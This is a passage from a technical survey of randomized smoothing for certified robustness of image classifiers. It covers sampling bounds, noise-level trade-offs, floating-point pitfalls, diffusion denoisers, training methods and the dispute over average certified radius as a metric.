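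Voráček's remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each vote such that, with probability at least 1 − α, every interval contains pA. He builds it in two ways. The simpler one computes a Clopper–Pearson interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16, … votes and assigns these intervals failure probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, …, which sum to α.

The other construction assigns an imaginary gambler to every possible value p of the unknown probability. The gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were correct. In a fair game, the chance that a gambler ever multiplies their starting money by 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, we can therefore discard p once its gambler's money has grown a thousandfold. The bets do not depend on p, so a computer can track all the gamblers with one running total.

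On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed on average 531 votes to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The betting method gives the same guarantee as CERTIFY, for each input separately and with the same α, without new assumptions about f. Images close to the threshold still take many votes, and narrowing pA to an interval of width 0.01 took about 200,000 votes on average.

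Voráček also improved the bound itself. Clopper–Pearson is the best deterministic bound, but it is cautious, because a count has only n + 1 possible values and the failure rate can equal α for only a few values of pA. When pA is above α^(1/n) the bound never fails at all, so part of the permitted failure probability goes unused. His version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and solves

P( Binomial(n, p̲) > k ) + W · P( Binomial(n, p̲) = k ) = α.

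This bound fails with probability exactly α, and Voráček proves that no valid bound is tighter. The improvement is largest near the ceiling, where it makes the sudden drop more gradual, but even there it is modest. With 100,000 unanimous votes and W = 0.5, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

### Replacing the votes with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid most runs of f. They run the network once and treat everything before its last layer as a linear function near the input. Gaussian noise in the pixels then becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores, whose spread they can calculate. They add an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights to this spread. They approximate the resulting distribution of class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for sets of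 numbers that add up to one. Then they draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

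There is a gap in the argument of Lin and colleagues, although they describe the result as a formal guarantee. The confidence bound accounts for the randomness of the Dirichlet samples but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real votes of f. Their main theorem limits the error of the last approximation, from Gaussian scores to Dirichlet, when the spread of the scores is small, but it does not limit the error of treating the network as linear. They justify the linear approximation for small noise, whereas noise at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image typically has length about 28, many times the certified radii.

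Their own results suggest that this error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5 and the new method certified 81.1%. Certifying that radius requires pA to be at least 0.84, and 100,000 real votes are enough to estimate pA to within about half a percentage point. If both figures are for the same network, as the set-up suggests, the formula gives a large majority for most images that is absent from the real votes. The certificate holds only if the approximation is accurate, which it does not seem to be here. Without a proven bound on the total error, the output is better treated as a fast estimate of robustness than as a certificate.

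### A guarantee for the average input

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee than the usual certificate does. It replaces the certificate, which takes a lot of computation, with a quick test called the proxy. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs f once, and approves the prediction if the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval is an input that the proxy approves even though the attacker has changed its prediction.

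To choose λ, they take a few hundred unlabelled inputs and run the full certificate on each. Only inputs that the full certificate rejects can lead to false approvals, so they set λ just high enough that the proxy rarely approves those. How rarely depends on the attack. The probability that the proxy approves is a Gaussian average of a yes-or-no function, so the speed limit on such averages applies. To keep false approvals below 5% under any perturbation of norm up to r, the rate on the unperturbed calibration inputs has to stay below

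Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ ).

At σ = 0.5 this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration rule adds one imaginary failure to the count as a precaution, so 500 inputs cannot establish a rate below 0.2%. The proxy therefore has to reject everything at r = 0.75, and the results for the standard ImageNet network stop before that radius. A variant that draws many noise samples for each calibration input needs more computation but reaches larger radii with a larger model.

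On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, against 70% for smoothing with 2,000 samples, and 2.3% were false approvals by the paper's measure. At r = 0.5, the proxy approved 29%, against 55% for smoothing. Approval takes one run of f instead of 1,950, but the predicted class still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the whole procedure takes 51 runs instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. If the system computes the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image, it certifies about as many images as smoothing alone, but the saving falls to a factor of 2.4.

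The proxy's remaining guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs and over the choice of calibration set. CERTIFY, by contrast, limits the chance of a false certificate for each image. With the proxy, false approvals may be concentrated in one class, because the guarantee doesn't limit the rate within each class. The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs behind future queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it can fail if the kind of images changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where a small known error rate is tolerable, such as when auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs to send to the full certificate.

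### Rounding errors

All of these procedures also assume that the computer adds true Gaussian noise to the input. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, and Voráček and Hein showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) that this can produce false certificates. Their example classifier takes a single number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x, which it always is in exact arithmetic. On a computer, the classifier returns 1 practically every time when x is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise.

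With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a, and the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound extends the radius to 1.9. Yet the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 from a.

The theorem depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ. After rounding, each starting point can reach only certain numbers, so the base classifier can detect which starting point was used. Each pixel reduces the overlap only slightly, but the reductions multiply over thousands of pixels, and two nearby images end up with almost no noisy copies in common. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with perfect certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They worry that a company could use such a trick to pass a robustness inspection.

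Ordinary networks do not seem to exploit rounding by accident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the usual procedure and a sound one gave almost identical certified accuracies. The sound procedure relies on pixel values being whole numbers from 0 to 255. It draws each noisy pixel directly from a Gaussian rounded to whole numbers, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, which avoids uncontrolled rounding. In the example above, it correctly certifies only 0.6.

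Certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if all images share the same noise, and 31.7 seconds if each image gets fresh noise. With shared noise, each individual certificate is still valid, but an unlucky draw can affect many images at once.

Other certificates have the same weakness. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a leading verifier. They propose interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every computed value and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

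## How the noise level trades accuracy against radius

For a fixed pA, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also destroys detail in the image, which lowers pA. Suppose f recognises a panda on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, so that pA = 0.99 and the radius is 0.58. If σ doubles, the radius grows to 0.82 if pA falls to 0.95, but shrinks to 0.42 if pA falls to 0.80.

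If doubling σ lowers pA to 0.88, the radius stays the same. A linear classifier would give this value, because its certified radius does not depend on σ. Doubling σ therefore increases the radius only where pA falls less than it would near a flat decision boundary.

A larger σ also raises the maximum radius that CERTIFY can return from a given number of votes, which is 3.81σ for 100,000 votes. For an input at distance 1 from a flat boundary, CERTIFY can return a radius of at most 0.46 at σ = 0.12, but about 0.99 at σ = 0.5.

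### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each of three noise levels. Later training methods raised the scores, but the pattern in their 2019 results is typical:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | **49%** | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0% | **37%** | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0% | **29%** | 26% |
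| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | **19%** |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | **12%** |

The best σ is 0.25 at radius 0.5, 0.50 at radius 1, and 1.00 at radii 2 and 3. A summary table in the paper lists σ = 0.50 as the best for radius 2, with a standard accuracy of 57%. This must be an error, because σ = 0.50 cannot certify any radius above 1.91, and the paper's detailed results attribute the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 to σ = 1.00.

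The curves for different σ cross because a given radius requires a different pA at each noise level. To certify radius r, pA, the share of noisy copies for which f returns the winning class, must be at least Φ(r/σ). At r = 0.75 this is 99.9% for σ = 0.25, 93% for σ = 0.50 and 77% for σ = 1.00. On CIFAR-10 the classifier with σ = 0.25 has the highest standard accuracy (77%, against 66% and 47%), but fewer images meet its stricter requirement. At radius 0.75 it certifies 25% of the test set, compared with 32% for σ = 0.50 and 28% for σ = 1.00. At radius 1.5 the classifier with σ = 1.00 certifies the most, 14% against 8% for σ = 0.50.

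These CIFAR-10 curves cross at radii well below the sampling ceilings. On ImageNet, σ = 0.50 still has higher certified accuracy than σ = 1.00 at radius 1.5, and the next radius in the results is above the ceiling for σ = 0.50. More samples might have kept its accuracy higher at larger radii.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 over a wider range of σ. Among correctly classified images, the average kept growing, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. When they counted misclassified images as radius 0, it peaked at about 0.5 for σ between 0.5 and 1, then fell to 0.32.

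Much of the lost accuracy is due to abstentions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports abstentions and wrong answers separately for what appear to be the same CIFAR-10 experiments. As σ increased from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 81% to 47%, while wrong answers rose from 15% to 24% and abstentions from 4% to 29%. Heavy noise spreads the votes over more classes, so the leading class more often falls short of the majority that CERTIFY needs. Estimating the runner-up's probability separately would avoid some of these abstentions.

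### Classes that shrink or vanish

Some accuracy would be lost even if f never made a mistake. Take two classes in the plane, where class A fills a disc of radius 1, class B fills the rest, and f is correct at every point. A noisy copy of the disc's centre stays inside the disc with probability

1 − exp( −1/(2σ²) ).

This falls below one half once σ exceeds 0.85. The smoothed classifier g then returns B at the centre and, since every other point has an even smaller share of its noisy copies in the disc, everywhere else too. Smaller values of σ leave a smaller disc:

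| σ | Radius of the disc where g returns A | Share of the original disc lost | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 6% | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 59% | 0.25 |
| above 0.85 | none | 100% | none for A |

Class B loses nothing. The certified radius at the centre also falls as σ grows, although σ multiplies it, because pA falls too fast.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that smoothing shrinks any class region that fits inside a ball once σ is large enough, and that the region vanishes as σ increases further. Gaussian noise vectors are typically longer in higher dimensions, so a ball-shaped region of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty.

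A narrow region that extends to infinity remains after smoothing but loses its tip. Suppose class A is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. A noisy copy of the point (a, a) stays in that quarter with probability Φ(a/σ)², which is above one half only if a > 0.545σ. The corner of the region therefore retreats by 0.77σ along the diagonal. The corner of a narrower wedge retreats further. Doubling σ doubles the retreat, because a wedge has the same shape at every scale. Mohapatra and colleagues proved the same proportionality for cones in higher dimensions.

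The result for bounded regions also applies to images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, all images fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. A class whose region lies entirely inside that ball cannot be certified anywhere once σ reaches about 0.71. Yet the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.00 certifies a third of the test images to radius 1. The class regions of its base classifier must therefore extend far outside the range of valid images, which is plausible because the base classifier was trained on noisy copies of images.

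The loss of accuracy is uneven across CIFAR-10 classes. For networks trained and smoothed with the same noise level, Mohapatra and colleagues report 67% accuracy on cats and 92% on automobiles at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.00, accuracy was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. They attribute the gap to compact class regions shrinking while others expand. But they did not measure the shape of the cat region, and cats may be harder to recognise under noise. Either way, average certified accuracy hides the difference, which matters if the classes are groups of people.

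### Choosing σ separately for each input

Using a single σ for every input is a compromise, because a small σ preserves the detail of f near a decision boundary, while a large σ increases the largest radius that a given number of samples can certify for inputs far from any boundary. Several groups therefore searched for the best σ for each test image and applied the usual radius formula. Súkeník and colleagues showed that these certificates are not valid.

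The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ at the same σ. If the procedure uses a different σ at x + δ, it uses a different classifier there, which the certificate at x doesn't cover. In the disc example, suppose the procedure chooses σ = 0.25 at the centre, returns A and certifies a radius of 0.85. If it chooses σ = 0.9 at a point 0.1 away, it returns B there, even though the point is well within the certified radius.

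One can repair the proof by finding the worst classifier for two Gaussians with different spreads. The region where the density ratio is high is then the inside or outside of a ball, rather than a half-space. The worst classifier returns the rival class inside the ball if the noise is narrower at x + δ than at x, and outside it if the noise is wider. Súkeník and colleagues derived the centres and radii of these balls and calculated their probabilities with the non-central chi-squared distribution.

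This worst case is severe in high dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the length of the noise is nearly constant at about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 24.9 for σ = 0.45, with a typical variation of about 0.3. A base classifier could therefore return "panda" at one noise level and "gibbon" at the other, based only on the noisy input's distance from x, and the proof has to cover such a classifier.

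With pA = 0.999, no certificate is possible, however close the two points are, if σ at the other point is below 95.3% of σ at x on CIFAR-10 or below 99.4% on ImageNet. The corresponding limit for MNIST, which has smaller 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, is 90.8%. Certifying a useful distance requires the two values of σ to be even more similar. A similar limit applies when σ is larger at the other point.

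Súkeník and colleagues then built a valid method for a σ that varies slowly. They require

| log σ(x₁) − log σ(x₂) | ≤ κ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

for every pair of inputs and a small constant κ. At distance a from x, σ must then lie between σ(x)·e^(−κa) and σ(x)·e^(κa). They proved that it is enough to check these two extreme values at each distance. Their σ grows with the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images lie further from a decision boundary.

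With κ = 0.01, σ can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method gave better certified accuracy than a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the ceiling. It was generally worse at 0.50. Standard accuracy and the differences between classes did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. It did much better on synthetic data that suited the rule for choosing σ, so a better rule for images might help, but the limits on how fast σ can vary would remain.

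### Discarding unhelpful noisy copies

The usual radius also becomes invalid if we keep pA high under heavy noise by discarding the copies on which f is unsure and counting only the rest, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed event, such as "f keeps this copy and returns panda", can change as the input moves. Panda's share of the surviving votes is that probability divided by the probability that f keeps a copy, which also changes, so the proof's limit does not apply to the share.

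In one example, the input is a single number and the noise level σ is 1. The classifier f returns class 0 below −1 and class 1 above 1, and its votes between those points are discarded because it is not confident enough there. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because by symmetry the winning class changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

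The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total. Class 0 then has probability Φ(−0.9) ≈ 0.18 and class 1 has probability Φ(−1.1) ≈ 0.14, and the full formula gives

½ · ( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.1,

which is the exact distance. The filter can stay in place, and the corrected certificate needs no further runs of f. For filters that keep a convex region of the input space, Khilji and colleagues proved that the usual formula is valid even for the surviving votes.

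### Several noisy steps

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) adapts smoothing to the input without choosing σ from the clean input. The procedure works in steps, each with its own noise level (σ₁, σ₂, and so on). The first step adds noise to the input. Each later step may use the earlier noisy results to decide how to process the input, and then adds fresh noise. The processing must not increase the distance between two inputs. A final classifier uses all the noisy results, and a vote over many runs of the whole procedure determines the prediction.

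The usual radius formula then holds with a combined noise level σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Noise levels of 1.0 and 0.577 in two successive steps combine to 0.5. At step i, with noise level σᵢ, an attacker can shift the mean of the noisy result by at most ‖δ‖₂/σᵢ standard deviations, whatever the earlier results were. The squares of these shifts add up, so the total shift is at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, where σ is the combined noise level. Lyu and colleagues took this rule from differential privacy. Averaging separate noisy copies of the input with the best weights gives the same σ, so adapting the later steps to earlier results does not reduce the radius at given vote probabilities.

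One defence against attackers who may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ limit) has two steps. First, a network uses a noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the clean image by this mask and then adds noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest, the second step needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee, because the attacker cannot use the removed pixels.

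This improved standard accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark they built from CIFAR-10 to test adaptation, and certified accuracy on ImageNet by at most 1.6 points. The masking has no such advantage under an ℓ2 limit, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixels the mask keeps.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same rule to a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Noisy comparisons with the input guide the model towards a clean version of the image, which the classifier then labels. The guarantee at each step may depend on earlier steps, provided that the total across all steps never exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

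## Making the base model accurate under noise

The certificate is valid for any base model f, but it is useful only if f gives the correct answer on most noisy copies of an input. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, f has to return the correct class on at least 84% of them. Networks trained in the usual way rarely do, and Lin and colleagues show that smoothing them gives much lower certified accuracy than smoothing networks trained with noise.

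A normally trained network has learned only from clean photographs, and a very noisy photograph resembles none of them. Its predictions vary from one noisy copy to the next, so no class gets a large enough share of the votes. The developer can either train the network on noisy images or remove most of the noise before the network classifies each image.

### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues used the simplest remedy. They added fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, at the same σ they later used for certification, and trained the network to minimise the usual logarithmic loss.

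This loss is an average over noisy copies, whereas the smoothed prediction depends on what the copies do together. An inequality connects the two. If F(x + η) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on a noisy copy, then

−log E[ F(x + η) ] ≤ E[ −log F(x + η) ],

because −log is a convex function. The right side is the training loss. The left side is the loss of a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Training on noisy copies therefore pushes down an upper bound on the loss that matters. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use the same inequality to explain a later method.

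Salman and colleagues went after the left side directly, with a method they called SmoothAdv. It is adversarial training against the smoothed classifier, using the corrected attack described earlier. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Move the image, in several gradient steps within a small ball, so that the average probability of the correct class over these noisy copies falls as far as possible.
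3. Add the same noise vectors to the moved image and update the network to classify the results correctly.

SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Adversarial training of f alone, without the average over noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Pre-training on other images raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but did not change it at radius 1. The attack makes training slow because every gradient step runs the network on all the noise vectors.

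MACER, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the network to maximise the certified radius directly, without using adversarial attacks. The radius depends on a count of votes, which changes in jumps as the network's weights change. The count therefore has no useful gradient, so methods of this kind have to optimise a smooth substitute.

Jeong and Shin (2020) instead added a penalty for inconsistent predictions. According to Hedayatnia and colleagues, the penalty favours predictions that are stable near an image and far from uniform over the classes. The second condition is necessary because a network that gives every class the same probability is perfectly stable but useless.

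Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared networks trained by all four methods. These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
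| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| Consistency penalty | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |

The three later methods perform similarly. Each more than doubles certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and loses three to five points of standard accuracy.

### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Training on noisy images means training a new classifier for every noise level, which is expensive for large models and impossible for a model that the user cannot retrain. In 2020 Salman and another group of collaborators proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a separate network, the denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier:

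f(x + η) = classifier( denoiser(x + η) ).

The proof treats f as a black box, so it applies to this pair just as it does to a single network. The noise must be added first, and each noisy copy must pass through both parts before its prediction is counted. The same construction works with an object detector in place of the classifier.

One can train the denoiser to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel, but it worked better to train it so that the classifier gives the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. Even so, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for a classifier trained on noisy copies. The shortfall came from weak denoisers rather than from the classifiers.

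### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to generate images. During training, such a model gets images at many levels of corruption, indexed by a time step t, and learns to predict the noise in them. The corrupted image at step t is

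x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t is a known number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. (This α_t has nothing to do with the failure probability α.)

Smoothing produces x + σz instead. Multiplying that by √α_t gives the right amount of image, and the amount of noise is also right if α_t·σ² = 1 − α_t. So the user looks up the time step at which

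σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t,

rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model once and passes the result to the classifier. One detail affects the numbers. These diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so noise at σ = 0.5 on the usual scale counts as 1.0 here and requires the step with α_t = 0.5. A single diffusion model covers every noise level, because only t changes.

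A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of runs, each removing a little noise and adding some fresh noise back. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers do better on the blurry result of a single run. The full process gives sharper images, but it invents details that sometimes belong to a different class. A single run is also the only practical option when each certificate takes thousands of noisy copies. Randomness seems to be the main problem with the full process, because a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise beat the single run. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, that method raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 36% to 54%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

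One reason a generative model denoises better than a network built for the purpose appears to be that it is trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on restricted ranges of noise and measured how often a fixed classifier recognised the denoised CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68% with one trained on three levels, and 72% with one trained on the full range.

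On ImageNet the unmodified pair certified 71% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result. It was also ahead at radius 1, with 54%, but at radius 3 it certified only 13%, against 20% for SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise even a single run produces content from the wrong class. Using fewer votes probably contributed too, since they took 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and most earlier work took 100,000. At σ = 1, an image can be certified at radius 3 with at most 3 wrong votes out of 10,000, or about 100 out of 100,000.

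Part of the gain comes from larger models and more training data. The ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and the denoiser 552 million, whereas the ResNet-50 used for SmoothAdv has about 26 million. The classifier was also trained on additional images. An experiment on CIFAR-10 separates some of these effects. The first row below uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and the second uses a larger one pre-trained on the much bigger ImageNet-21k. For the other two rows, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the same classifiers (trained them a little further) on denoised images.

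| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 data only | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| With extra data | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 data only, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| With extra data, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

A short round of fine-tuning improved results about as much as the larger classifier with its extra data. The third row also beats SmoothAdv without outside data by almost 6 points at radius 0.5, but not at radius 1. However, the computation is slow. At the reported 825 images per second, 100,000 votes for one small CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

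### Fine-tuning, and the best results so far

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ slightly from clean ones. If ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise z, the denoised image differs from the original by σ(z − ẑ), so the error grows with σ even if the estimate stays equally good. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local smoothing step after denoising to bring the denoised versions of an image into a common region before classification. Most later work adapts the classifier instead.

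Updating every weight of a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so several groups use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. The best-known form, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 768 × 768, it has about 590,000 entries, while B (768 × 2) and A (2 × 768) together have 3,072.

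In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) used LoRA and similar techniques to fine-tune a classifier directly on noisy images, without a denoiser. They claim certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet, but give no radius for these headline figures. A similar classifier reaches 97.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the first figure can only refer to a very small radius or very light noise.

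They also propose a version for models available only through an online interface. A small trained network produces a pattern that is added to the image. Their formula computes the pattern from the clean image and adds the noise afterwards, so the usual radius holds around the modified image. An attacker who changes the original image may also change the pattern, so certifying the original would require showing that adding the pattern never moves two images further apart.

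Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, kept the diffusion model and fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA. Denoising can change the object in an image. If it turns a panda into a dog, training the classifier to answer "panda" teaches it something false. They therefore trained only on denoised copies that the classifier still labelled correctly, and repeated this selection throughout training. When the classifier labelled every copy of an image correctly, they also trained on adversarially altered versions of those copies. On ImageNet, this changed 0.9 million parameters of an 87-million-parameter classifier that had been pre-trained on two billion image–text pairs. Certified accuracy at radius 2 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' much larger classifier.

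Hedayatnia and colleagues apply the adversarial attack to the noise instead. They draw a noise vector, change it slightly in the direction that most worsens the classifier's performance after denoising, and fine-tune on the resulting image. With an 87-million-parameter classifier and the same 552-million-parameter denoiser, they report the highest ImageNet figures of any method discussed here.

The next table gives the certified accuracy at each radius for the best noise level, rounded to whole percentages. Jang and colleagues' figure at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 comes from a sample of 1,000 test images.

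| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56 | 45 | 28 | 73 | 58 | 38 |
| MACER (2020) | 57 | 43 | 25 | 71 | 59 | 38 |
| Consistency penalty (2020) | 50 | 44 | 24 | 69 | 58 | 38 |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33 | 14 | – | 56 | 41 | 19 |
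| Diffusion model, unchanged classifier (2022) | 71 | 54 | 30 | 77 | 63 | 32 |
| Jang and colleagues (2024) | 72 | 60 | 39 | 80 | 68 | 40 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 70 | 63 | 47 |

I would not read much into the last row's lead on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their percentages could easily be off by 8 or 9 points, while Jang and colleagues tested 1,000.

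The CIFAR-10 figure of 47% at radius 1 is more striking, because it comes from a ResNet-110, the same small network as in the 2019 experiments. But plain fine-tuning in the same paper already reached 43%, compared with the 36% that Carlini and colleagues reported with a larger network. About 4 points of the 11-point lead therefore seem to come from the new training method, and the rest from the set-up or the sample of 500 test images.

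*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness inside a network whose layers limit how far apart two inputs can move. It reports certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 56% on ImageNet and 57% on CIFAR-10, less than the diffusion methods achieve. Its comparison with earlier work is unreliable. It reports certificates at radius 1.5 for older smoothing methods at σ = 0.25, although 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.95 at that noise level. It also lists the 2019 ImageNet baseline at 0% for radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%.

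### The dispute over the average certified radius

Many papers on training summarise a model by its average certified radius, the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

Their first objection concerns a classifier that gives every input the same label. On a test set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time, and its certified radius on those inputs is limited only by the number of votes. Compare it with a classifier that has pA = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, at σ = 1:

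| Votes per input | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, pA = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of votes grows, and beyond 200 votes the constant classifier always scores higher. With the usual 100,000 votes, it scores about 1.9, while the classifier that is right on every input scores less than 1.3.

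The score also puts too much weight on images that the model already classifies confidently. With 100,000 votes, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising a misclassified image from pA = 0 to 0.76. Raising an image from 0.1 to 0.45 adds nothing, because pA is still below 0.5.

Sun and colleagues found this bias in trained models. More CIFAR-10 images had pA near 1 under the later methods than under plain training on noisy copies, but more also had pA near 0. To show the extent of the bias, they changed plain noise training in three ways: they discarded hard images after an initial phase, showed the remaining images with larger estimated radii more often, and turned each noise vector towards a direction that fools the classifier without changing the vector's length. At σ = 0.5, these changes raised the average radius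 from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method, but lowered standard accuracy from 68.7% to 59.3%.

The progress in training is still real. The same modified network certifies 29% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 9% for plain noise training, and a user who needs that radius would prefer it. But a single average hides the trade-off. Jang and colleagues' selection of denoised images involves a similar one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, their full method raised the average radius from 0.633 to 0.784 compared with plain fine-tuning, but lowered standard accuracy from 54% to 48%.

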